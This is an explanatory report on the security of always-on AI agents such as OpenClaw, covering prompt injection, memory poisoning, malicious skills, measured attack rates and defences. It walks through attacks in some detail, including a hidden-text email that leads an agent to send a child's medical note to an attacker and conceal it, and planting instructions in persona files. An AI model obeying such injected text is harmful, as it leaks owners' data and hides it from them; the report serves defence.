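# Always-on AI agents and the security of networks and public systems

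## What an always-on AI agent is and how it differs from a chat assistant

An always-on AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks over days or months without a person starting each one. The program connects the model to tools, which are other software it can use to read data or make changes, such as an email account, a database or a command line. It keeps a memory between tasks and starts work when something triggers it, such as a new message or a set time of day. A chat assistant may run on the same model, but it answers when a person writes to it and leaves any action to that person. Always-on agents spread widely in early 2026, and by the end of May three Chinese government bodies and security agencies from five countries had published documents on AI agents.

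### One inbox, handled twice

Suppose a parent gets a steady stream of email from a school, most of it unimportant. With a chat assistant, she opens a message, pastes it into the chat window and asks what she has to do. The assistant replies that she has to return a permission form by Thursday. She signs the form and puts the date in her calendar herself. If the assistant has misread the date, she has a fair chance of noticing because the email is still in front of her. The assistant does nothing unless she opens the chat window and asks.

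In *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, Rudolph (2026), community manager at the foundation behind the OpenClaw agent, suggests giving it this chore. OpenClaw is open-source, meaning anyone may read, copy and change its code. Rudolph suggests having it watch the inbox for school emails and send a Telegram message when something important comes in. The parent sets this up once, and the agent then repeats a cycle that Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) derived from a survey of open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*.

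The program waits in an endless loop for an event to start the cycle. The event can be an incoming message, a signal from another web service or a timer. OpenClaw calls its timer the "heartbeat". According to *Automation*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default and has the model check the inbox, calendar and notifications in a single turn. When the event is a message, a component called the gateway first checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. This check doesn't cover people who email the parent, whose messages the agent will open a moment later.

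Next, the model reads its input. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to supply everything it needs each time. Pirch and colleagues write the model's background instructions as a function, *p* = *f*(*I*, *M*, *T*, *S*, *C*), where *I* is the agent's identity (its name, its style and its owner's preferences), *M* is the stored memory relevant to the event, *T* is the available tools, *S* is the descriptions of its add-on skills, and *C* is the recent conversation. The event follows as a separate prompt. In the school example, *M* might include the child's name and class.

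The model then produces the next step, perhaps after writing out a plan. It can only output text, so to check the mailbox it writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a search for mail from the school's address since yesterday. The surrounding program, called the runtime, picks the request out of the text, runs the tool and appends the result to the same list of messages that holds the instructions. It then calls the model again with the longer list. Now that the list includes the school's email, the model requests a second tool call to send the parent a Telegram message. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when the number of steps reaches a cap.

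Before the program goes back to waiting, the agent may record in a file that the parent has been told about Thursday's form, so the next heartbeat does not produce the same alert. When the accumulated text becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the agent condenses it. Pirch and colleagues call this a sensitive operation because tool errors or text planted by an attacker can remain in the condensed version and influence what the agent does weeks later.

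The model is idle for most of the day, while an ordinary program around it keeps running. In OpenClaw, the scheduler runs "inside the Gateway process, not inside the model", according to its guide to scheduled jobs. The job list is stored in a database, so it survives a restart and isn't affected by closing the chat window.

The parent now sees much less than she did before. She gets a Telegram message, or no message, instead of seeing the email, the answer and her own calendar entry. The channel and the settings determine how many of the steps in between she sees. If the agent wrongly skips an email as unimportant, she can't distinguish that from a day when no important email arrived.

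### Parts and definitions

Pirch and colleagues use the software developer Simon Willison's short definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give a longer one in their May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance describes an agentic AI system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. It also includes tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows in the system. It counts permissions, which define what an agent may do and to which users, tools and systems, among the agent's key attributes.

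Some of these parts overlap. For example, a mailbox is an outside data source when the agent reads it and a tool when the agent sends from it. Some systems can also create sub-agents, which are other agents that handle part of the task. The school agent might give a sub-agent a forty-page term calendar to search, then wait for the answer.

Three Chinese bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued their Implementation Opinions on agents on 8 May 2026. The translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* defines an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry things out on its own. This definition lists abilities without naming a technology, so it could cover a delivery robot as well as an email assistant. The six agencies list components and focus on systems with a language model at the core. They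 also include permissions in their description of an agent, whereas the Chinese text covers authority in a later clause, which distinguishes between decisions only the user may take, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone.

Neither definition requires an agent to stay on, so both cover a coding agent that finishes an hour after a programmer starts it. Persistence therefore needs its own definition. An agent is persistent if it can start work without a fresh request and carries stored information from one task to the next. A system can meet one of these conditions without the other. Many chat assistants, for example, remember their users but never start work on their own.

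### Autonomy, persistence, access and self-extension

A system can have any of four properties without the others: persistence, autonomy, access and self-extension. People often use "autonomous" to mean everything unusual about agents, but autonomy in the narrow sense is about whether the system or a person picks the next step. Access is what the system can read, change or send. Self-extension is the ability to gain new abilities while running, by installing add-ons or rewriting its own code. The table splits persistence into its two halves.

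| System | Picks its own steps | Starts without a request | Remembers between tasks | Can change things | Extends itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup script | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chatbot that can browse | Within one answer | No | Sometimes | Hardly | No |
| Read-only nightly summariser | A little, or not at all | Yes | Depends on the design | Only by sending its summary | No |
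| Fixed rule that blocks logins | No | Yes | Only a count of attempts | Yes | No |
| OpenClaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For decades, administrators have run scripts that start by themselves, such as one that copies a company's files to another server at two every morning. Such a script may be able to read all the company's data, but it is not an agent, because someone wrote each command in advance and the script runs them in the same order every night. A wrong command can still do great damage, but a colleague can find the error by reading the script. OpenClaw's scheduler is the same kind of software, except that it starts an AI agent instead of a fixed list of commands.

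A chatbot that can browse the web is harder to classify. It picks search terms, opens a page and searches again if the page is no use, so it is an agent in Willison's sense while it is answering. But it then stops, and a person decides what to do with the result, so it still counts as a chat assistant unless it can also do things like log in to a shop and buy something. The distinction matters because, as Li, Li and Li (2026) explain in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, hostile text on a web page may spoil a text-only system's answer, but it may lead an agent with tools to fetch a secret or transfer data.

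A program that reads the day's mail at midnight and sends a summary may be either a scheduled script or an always-on agent. If the programmer fixed the steps (fetch, summarise, send) and the model chooses only the words, it is a scheduled script with a language model inside. If the model can choose which messages to open and which attachments to follow up, and keeps notes for the next night, it is an always-on agent with narrow access. Calling either version "read-only" somewhat understates the risk. The program has read the whole mailbox and has to send its output somewhere, so a wrong address exposes a good deal. People also act on summaries, so they may miss a deadline that the summary omits, even though the program altered nothing.

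A rule that locks any account after ten failed passwords in a minute is automated decision-making, because it acts on people at once and nobody approves the individual case. It doesn't use AI, so it falls outside the six agencies' definition. Yet it can lock out an employee who forgot her password over the holidays. Some of the problems that people blank on agents come from automatic action in general and are older than language models. An advantage of the rule is that anyone can read it and work out beforehand which logins it will block. An agent that judges from context whether a login looks suspicious might catch an attacker who tries nine passwords and waits. But no one can predict its decisions in the same way, because the same instructions can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and what else is in its context.

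Li and colleagues also list four hazards: untrusted content from outside, autonomous continuation of tasks, extensibility and privileged access. Their list differs only in leaving out persistence, which is arguably less a hazard in itself than a condition that lets the other hazards arise more often, at up to 48 heartbeats a day, and be less often observed. They call their four "individually manageable but jointly destabilizing", a claim they argue from design without presenting an experiment. The claim is plausible, because a malicious email can do little harm through a system that can change nothing, and broad access is less dangerous in a system that runs only commands its owner has read.

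### OpenClaw

OpenClaw has all four properties to a high degree, which makes it a good example, though perhaps an extreme one. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025 (GitHub, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*). It runs on the user's own device or in the cloud, and the user talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging service. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides it into seven components, and a message passes through most of them in turn. The interface converts the message into a common format, and the gateway checks and routes it. The runtime breaks the task into steps and calls the reasoning engine, a language model that the user can choose from several companies. The skill system supplies add-ons, and the memory system supplies stored information. The execution nodes then carry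 out actions on the machine, using its files, command line and web browser.

Wang and colleagues describe the agent's memory as a set of databases. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that they keep memory in text files, some for lasting lessons and some for daily notes. In both designs, the memory remains after a task ends. Other text files hold the agent's identity, which it creates on first use by asking its owner a series of questions. These files usually include some security rules, but the model is only told to follow them. No separate mechanism enforces them, and text the model reads later can lead it to ignore them.

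An always-on agent extends itself through skills. A skill is mostly a written description of how to reach a goal with the agent's tools, which are executable programs with defined inputs, such as one that sends an email. A skill can also include new programs. When following a skill, the model chooses which tools to use as it works. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and an agent can install one itself or modify its own code.

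Persistence has several mechanisms besides the heartbeat. Scheduled jobs run at exact times. "Standing orders" give the agent permanent authority for a defined activity, and the program inserts them into every session. An optional feature, "inferred commitments", lets the agent follow up without being asked. For example, if the user mentions a job interview, the agent may later ask how it went. A scheduled job run in isolation creates an entry in a ledger of background tasks, which the owner can audit, but a heartbeat does not. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* adds that heartbeat messages go to no contact until the user selects one.

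Pirch and colleagues compare this kind of agent to an operating system. The language model corresponds to an untrusted user, the tools to the functions that user may call, and the runtime to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what each program can access. A real kernel enforces its decisions whatever the user does, but the researchers found that in many OpenClaw-style agents the model, tools, memory and file access all operate at one level of trust, and the barriers between them are partly instructions in English. These findings describe the software as of about May 2026. OpenClaw 2.0 followed on 30 August, and Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reports stronger sandboxing (running code in a closed-off area), role-based permissions, approval controls and auditing, so parts of the criticism may no longer apply.

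It is hard to establish how many people use OpenClaw. The usual figure is its number of stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, but a star is a bookmark that a user can add with one click without installing the software. Willison (2026) noted 196,000 stars on 15 February 2026, less than three months after the first code appeared. Pirch and colleagues put the figure above 360,000 in May, the sixth highest on the site. By 26 August it was about 388,000, and other developers had made 81,000 copies of the code. The project gained over 160,000 stars between February and May but fewer than 30,000 between May and late August, which fits Franzen's remark that the excitement peaked in March and then cooled substantially. Development did not slow, however. Rudolph counts 933 contributors to version 2.0, which contains roughly half of all the code changes the project has ever accepted.

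Other developers have also adopted the design. Li and colleagues list 31 OpenClaw-like projects, including OpenClaw itself, and some are small enough to run on a cheap microcontroller. Meta launched an agent called Muse on 8 September 2026 and acknowledged OpenClaw as its inspiration. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), an AI-written digest of a news story, reports that Muse drew over 500,000 users and two million prompts in its first week. If those numbers are right, users sent about four prompts each on average, which looks more like trying the agent out than relying on it.

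Organisations want such agents for mostly repetitive work that arrives at all hours. The six-agency guidance gives scenarios in which agents approve purchases and write to suppliers, sort customer support tickets, and install security patches on every device in a company. The agencies accept that agents can take over repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks, but add that an organisation might do better to abolish a low-value process than to automate it. Continuity is another attraction. OpenClaw's developers built shared sessions so that they could pass half-finished work to a colleague without losing the agent's context. These attractions make it harder to restrict agents. When the maintainers tightened the limits on what the agent could access, users complained, and Steinberger told GitHub that it is "often a hard game" to make an agent both convenient and safe by default.

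### The security vocabulary

Security engineers classify harm to information by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct and that only people with permission can change them. Availability means that they work when someone needs them. The school agent can violate all three. It can forward a child's medical note to the wrong contact, put a Thursday event on Tuesday in the calendar, or send so many requests to the mail server that the provider suspends the account. An attack or a mistake could cause any of these.

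The agent needs credentials, such as a password or secret key, to prove to a system who is asking. A token is a credential that a service issues to a program as a string of characters, often for a limited purpose or period. Whoever holds a valid token can generally use it, so a mail server that receives one cannot easily tell the agent from a thief. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, malicious actors can steal keys and tokens when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or store them carelessly. The parent in the school example gives a chat assistant only the email she pastes into it, whereas an always-on agent that checks her inbox overnight must be able to open it while she is asleep.

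Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as needed. The school agent, for example, would be allowed to read mail from one sender and to message one Telegram account. The six agencies give two examples of the rule being broken: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The rule is easy to apply when the task is fixed, but a general assistant is attractive because its tasks are open-ended. In Rudolph's second example, the user's brother asks which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent searches the mail for the receipt and sends him the answer. To do this, it needs access to the whole mailbox and permission to write to relatives. Least privilege depends on knowing the task in advance, and nobody could have listed this request beforehand. Pirch and colleagues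 would instead attach permissions to each skill, so that a weather skill could not read private email, but they found such fine-grained control uncommon in practice.

The attack surface of a system is the sum of the places where an attacker can try to get in or influence it. Every tool, data source and memory store adds to an agent's attack surface. By May 2026, OpenClaw had more than 100 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, including 5 of critical and 41 of high severity. The number is probably high partly because researchers look hardest at widely discussed software. Most catalogued flaws are faults in code, which developers can repair, but an agent's attack surface also includes the text it reads. Anyone who knows the parent's email address can send text to the model, and the agent may follow it as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

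## How text from outside can take over an agent

Prompt injection is text that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in material that the agent should only process, such as an email, a web page or a file. Always-on agents mostly face the indirect form, because a stranger usually can't message an agent but can easily write to its owner.

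### Instructions and data in one sequence

Programmers met a similar problem in databases long before language models. A website that looks up customers by name builds a database command around whatever the visitor types, so a visitor could type a piece of command language into the name box and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command first, with a blank for the name, and sending the name separately. The database works out what the command does before it receives the name, so nothing in the name can change it. This keeps code apart from data, whereas in an agent built on a language model "instructions are data", as Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) put it in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*.

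A language model receives one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next from all of them. The surrounding program inserts markers to show where the owner's request ends and a tool's result begins, but the markers are tokens too. Developers train models to give some parts of the sequence more authority than others. This makes a model less likely to obey the wrong text, but no separate mechanism prevents it from doing so. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that put forged markers and fragments of chat format in outside content, so that the model may take the attacker's text for part of the owner's conversation. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, successive tools share one context, and the output of one can influence how the model uses the next.

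Even if markers could not be forged, an agent would still have to work out which requests in outside text to act on. The school's email about Thursday's form contains an instruction, and the parent wants the agent to act on it, at least by alerting her. An agent that ignored every request in her mail would be useless for this chore. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule that a tool's output may supply values for the next step, such as a file's location, but may not determine what that step is. The rule is clear enough for a file's location, but less clear when a teacher asks each parent to forward a notice to the other. An agent that forwards the notice has obeyed text from outside, but it may also have done what its owner would like. Whether this counts as prompt injection depends on the owner's wishes, which the model has to guess.

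### From an email to a tool call

Suppose an attacker wants a child's medical note from a parent's mailbox. He writes an email that looks like a school notice about an upcoming event and adds a passage meant for the parent's agent, perhaps in text too pale for a person to notice. The passage describes sending the note to an outside address as a routine step in handling the mail.

At the next heartbeat, the agent fetches new school mail, and the attacker's passage joins the parent's instructions in the list of messages. This is normal, since reading the mail is the agent's job. If the model treats the passage only as content, it requests a Telegram alert about the event. But if it treats the passage as part of its task, it requests a search for the medical note and then asks the mail tool to send the note to the attacker's address.

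The runtime checks that this request has the right form and that the agent may send mail. Both checks pass, because the parent had allowed the agent to send mail for other purposes. The mail server receives a valid token and delivers the message. The model then also sends the Telegram alert about the event, so the parent sees nothing unusual. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its own access.

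Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built their tests around this kind of concealment in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. Text in a fake marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The log of tool calls would reveal the attack, but the researchers consider such logs too long and complex for users to inspect in practice.

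The attacker doesn't need to know much about his victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that he can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and wait for agents to summarise it.

### Jailbreaks and ordinary software flaws

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the harmful action is often one the agent performs every day, such as forwarding a document. Forwarding is harmful only because of who receives the document, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily protect it against injection. For example, Reflection AI's Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest share among the open-weight models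 the company compared. Yet five of those models resisted injection better than Beam on both of the company's injection tests.

Injection also differs from the ordinary code faults listed in the CVE catalogue. Ying and colleagues describe one such fault in OpenClaw, known as ClawJacked. When a victim clicked on a malicious link, the browser connected to a gateway the attacker controlled and sent it the victim's authentication token. The attacker could then run commands on the machine without getting a model to follow injected instructions. Injection has no faulty line of code to correct, and it doesn't work reliably. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked, many failed on the same model.

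Some attacks exploit both a software flaw and the model's tendency to follow text from outside. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, an indirect injection that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the user. EchoLeak has its own CVE entry. A company can repair the particular route by which data escapes, but the model's tendency to follow outside text remains.

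### When an injection leaks data

An injection can leak data only if the agent can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the agent has no private data, an attacker can still make it send mail but has nothing to steal. If it reads no untrusted content, the attacker has no way to reach the model. If it can't send anything, it might still delete a file but can't leak one. The school agent meets all three conditions because it holds the medical note, reads mail from strangers and can write to anyone.

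An agent that may only read web pages can still leak data, because the address it requests can contain the data. Pirch and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds one channel restricted can choose another, so an outgoing filter has to cover browsing, email, messaging, the command line and add-ons. If the parent lets the school agent send messages only to her own Telegram account, but the agent also opens links in emails, data can still leak through those links.

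This condition concerns confidentiality. The hidden deadline in Dziemian's scenario damaged integrity instead, so the attacker did not need a way to get data out. Anthropic therefore uses a broader test, under which any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user.

The three parts also don't have to be present in the same task. An always-on agent could read a hostile web page on Monday, when it has no private data in its context, and save a note about it. On Thursday it could open the mailbox with that note among its instructions.

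### Poisoned memory and malicious skills

Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in an agent's stored memory so that they affect later tasks. Wang and colleagues stress that the effect can last long after its source is gone. In the school example, the parent might delete the suspicious email, but the sentence the agent copied into its notes would stay. The delay also makes the attack hard to trace, because the note does no harm until a later task, when the hostile email is no longer present.

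*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether hostile text can make a lasting change to an agent and whether a planted instruction later leads the agent to do harm. In the first test, the researchers gave an agent clean files, an ordinary task and material that contained hostile text. The attack succeeded if the agent copied the attacker's instruction into one of its permanent files or installed a malicious skill. In the second test, they planted the instruction themselves and checked whether the agent carried out the harmful act during a later task. A language model wrote the cases, and the researchers ran a fixed set of them on seven agent programs with up to four models each. On one of these programs, OpenClaw, planting succeeded in 65.7% of cases and the later act in 69.2%, averaged over the four models.

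These rates are so high partly because the researchers kept only cases that had worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of the first 1,500 cases generated, 20.1% of those meant to plant an instruction and 46.1% of those meant to make the agent act on one later passed. Multiplying the two suggests that roughly 9% of such machine-written attacks would succeed from start to finish. This estimate is crude because no case ran through both halves and some failed because of faults in their set-up. It also applies to the model that proved easiest to attack. GPT-5.4, which was not used to select cases, still planted the instruction in 64.7% of the selected cases and acted on it in 44.7%. A working case cost under ten cents to generate, so an attacker could afford many failures.

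On OpenClaw, attackers had the highest success rate, 71.1%, when writing to SOUL.md, which describes the agent's persona. Malicious instructions already planted in AGENTS.md, the file for standing instructions, led to harm in 77.8% of cases. Li, Hu and colleagues think agents treat the persona file as less sensitive and give the instruction file more authority.

An owner may also install a malicious skill. Its instructions work like an injection, and any programs it includes work like other malware. Pirch and colleagues add that a skill can replace a trusted tool with a compromised one of the same name, so that a sensible request from the model runs the wrong program. The skill stays installed after the task it was installed for, and the agent may use it again months later.

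Tricking an agent into installing a skill was the hardest kind of planting in nearly every program tested, probably because the agent has to find, download and install a package instead of copying a sentence. Attackers often don't need to trick the agent, because owners install skills themselves. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills, including some on the marketplace ClawHub that disguised credential theft as a routine part of setup. Ying and colleagues found in March that nobody rigorously audited ClawHub's skills before release. Cisco, cited in Wang and colleagues' survey, found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 skills, but a vulnerability may be an honest mistake, so this figure doesn't show how many skills were malicious.

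### How often attacks succeed

In the largest of these experiments, Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. Each contestant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. They could see the conversation so far, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and could revise their text after each reply. In nearly every scenario, they also had to make the agent's final answer hide what had happened.

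Of the contestants' 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the final count, at least one attempt still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Real attackers rarely know the whole conversation or the exact tool call they need, so the researchers treat the contest's success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The contest didn't test attacks built up over several exchanges. The averages also include many attempts by beginners, and a few skilled contestants produced much of the success.

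Newer models mostly resist such attacks better. The contest's organiser, the security company Gray Swan, took 1,804 attacks from its competitions that had worked across many models and ran them on later ones. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers' success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Contestants had developed these attacks against other models, so someone who could practise on Fable 5.1 itself would presumably succeed more often.

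According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. In November, Reflection AI published rates for 11 open-weight models on two sets of tasks. The tests used a single fixed message in which the attacker poses as the user.

| Model | Source | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Proven attacks from contests | 0.1% for one attempt, 1.0% for 15 |
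| GPT-6 Sol | Cross, October 2026 | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Reflection AI, November 2026 | One fixed message | 0.0% and 0.2% |
| Beam | Reflection AI, November 2026 | One fixed message | 3.1% and 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Reflection AI, November 2026 | One fixed message | 32.5% and 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | Reflection AI, November 2026 | One fixed message | 43.4% and 45.4% |

The table's results can't be used to rank models across sources, because a fixed message is much easier to resist than a collection of proven attacks. Kimi K3 had no failures in 949 trials, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would do the same about one time in twenty. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in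 finding weaknesses, but success against one model from each provider is enough to show that none of them has solved the problem.

### The exposure sum

A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but an always-on agent may read hostile text many times. If each hostile item takes over the agent with probability *p*, it fails to do so with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

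1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.1%, an agent that reads 12 hostile items a year has a yearly risk of about 1.2%. At 20 hostile items a day, the risk is about 45% after 30 days (600 items) and over 99% after a year (7,300 items). A company's public support address is more likely to receive that many than a family's inbox, because *n* counts only hostile items. To keep its yearly risk at 1% with 7,300 hostile items, the company would need a *p* of about one in 700,000, and none of the tests above is large enough to establish a rate that low. The family can't ignore *p* just because its *n* is small, since twelve hostile items a year at GPT-6 Sol's 2.9% would give a yearly risk of about 29%.

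The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which fits older data poorly when there are many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one very strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. With a 4.7% chance of success per attempt, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

A likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all agents are immune and the other half have a *p* of 0.2%. The average *p* is 0.1%, but after 7,300 hostile items only about half of all agents have been taken over, because the rest are immune. The formula overstates the risk when such differences persist from one attempt to the next. If *p* instead varies at random from one item to the next, the formula holds with the average *p*.

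Fable 5.1 fits the formula much better. Its results included five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, from which the formula predicts 0.7% for ten attempts and 1.0% for 15, exactly the figures Anthropic reports. For Claude Opus 5, the formula gives 3.9% and 5.8%, somewhat above the reported 3.6% and 4.8%. At such low success rates, the formula is little more than *n* times *p*, so this agreement over 15 attempts is weak evidence that it holds over 7,300 attempts.

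For the same model, *p* also varies with the test and the type of attack. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed at most 1% of the time on two older sets of tests, yet Li, Hu and colleagues planted instructions through them in more than 60% of their selected cases on OpenClaw. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of injections in compliance documents, found an average success rate of 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Four types of attack succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have succeeded far more often than the average.

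Attackers who adapt can raise *p* over time. In the contest, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests a constant success rate. For several models, though, successes rose faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found an attack they could reuse. Once such an attack circulates, it threatens every owner of an agent with the same weakness at about the same time, so their risks are no longer independent. Developers also adapt, by training later models on the attacks they have seen.

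Persistence makes the first successful attack more harmful. With 20 hostile items a day and a *p* of 0.1%, the formula gives an average wait of 50 days for that success. An attack on a chat assistant without memory usually ends with the conversation, but if an attack reaches an always-on agent's memory, every later task may start from the poisoned file until someone finds it.

### Defences and what they cost

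Developers first try to make the model more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used the injections it produced to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the Sol version then failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but on 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect failure rate matters more for an agent that reads mail from other people.

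Resisting attacks doesn't seem to require a less capable model. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a test of difficult science questions and found that attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, though the correlation was not statistically significant. A low success rate can still be misleading. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded 1.2% of the time in one of Reflection AI's tests, partly because the model often failed to complete tasks even without an attack, finishing only 61% of them.

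A simpler defence is to add a warning to the model's instructions. Reflection AI added a short policy that the model should treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them. With this policy, Inkling 1T's attack rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% on one test and from 45.4% to 4.6% on the other. Beam's fell from 3.1% to 0.3% and from 3.6% to zero. Across the models, the share of ordinary tasks completed changed by between −5.2 and +6.6 points. Much of this is probably noise, because a single task is worth 1.7 points on the smaller test.

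That is a large benefit for a few lines of text, but it applies to one fixed message. Gray Swan also tested Beam, in other agent programs, against an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one did. Nobody has measured how much the policy would help against that attacker.

Filters work outside the model. Anthropic uses one that inspects tool results for likely injections before the model acts on them. In its coding agent, Claude Code, a second filter blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Few figures show how much filters help. VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures in March 2026 and found that only one developer had published results with safeguards on and off. SuperAlign, a website, repeats Anthropic's figures for an agent that used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to operate a computer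 through its screen. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Filters also stop legitimate work. Anthropic's system card gives no figure for this effect for its injection filters, but it does for the filters that screen for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. During Gray Swan's tests, those filters sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model. If a user's harmless coding task triggers one of them, the older model does the work instead.

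The most ambitious defences change the agent's design so that a deceived model can do less. Dziemian and colleagues call for keeping untrusted text away from decisions about what to do next. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own small context with defined inputs and outputs, and they found no agent that did this deliberately. In the school example, one model could see only the parent's request and set the steps in advance: read the message, extract the date, send the alert. A second model, without tools, would read the email and return only a date. An attacker could make it return the wrong date but couldn't add a step that sends the medical note. But the agent would get stuck if a genuine email required an unplanned step, such as fetching the form from the school's website. *ZoneClaw* (2026) applies separation to an OpenClaw-style agent's memory by dividing it into zones.

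Li, Hu and colleagues found that hardened agent programs resisted attacks better but completed fewer ordinary tasks. On SeClaw, planting succeeded in 13.0% of cases and the later harmful act in 10.5%, compared with 65.7% and 69.2% on OpenClaw. SeClaw completed 52.8% and 50.2% of the ordinary tasks in the two halves of the test, compared with 78.5% and 72.9% for OpenClaw. ZeroClaw fell in between, with attack rates of 26.3% and 35.8% and completion rates of 72.2% and 61.0%. All these tasks contained an attack, so some may have gone unfinished because the agent detected a problem and stopped.

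A third hardened program, NemoClaw, still had attack rates of 56.2% and 50.9%, although it runs the whole agent in a sandbox and filters its network traffic. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach outside it, but the agent still has to write to its own memory, and that access may be all an attacker needs for the first half of the attack.

Owners can also remove one of the three conditions for a leak by holding the agent to least privilege, though it then can't do jobs that need wider access. This limit doesn't depend on the model's judgment, and no wording in an email can get around it if the runtime enforces it. A hostile email could still make the school agent leave Thursday's form out of its alert.

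## Agent identities and permissions

To limit an agent's access, a system has to establish which agent is making a request (identification), check proof of that identity, such as a token (authentication), and decide whether the agent may do what it requests (authorisation). Organisations call this work identity and access management. These checks don't show whether the person running the agent wanted the action.

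### What an agent can do, may do and should do

An agent *can* do whatever its tools, its credentials and the machine it runs on make possible. It *may* do what someone with the right to grant access has allowed. It *should* do what its operator, the person or organisation running it, meant it to do. For a nightly backup script these are nearly the same, because it can read the company's files, has permission to, and exists for that purpose.

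What the school agent can do, what it is permitted to do, and what the parent wants it to do are not always the same. The agent could send the child's medical note to a stranger, and the parent's settings permitted this, but she never meant it to. Now suppose an old email contains her password for the school's website. The agent can log in with it, although nobody gave it permission to. It is unclear whether she would want it to, though she does want the form, which is on the website. The website will let the agent in either way, because it only checks the password.

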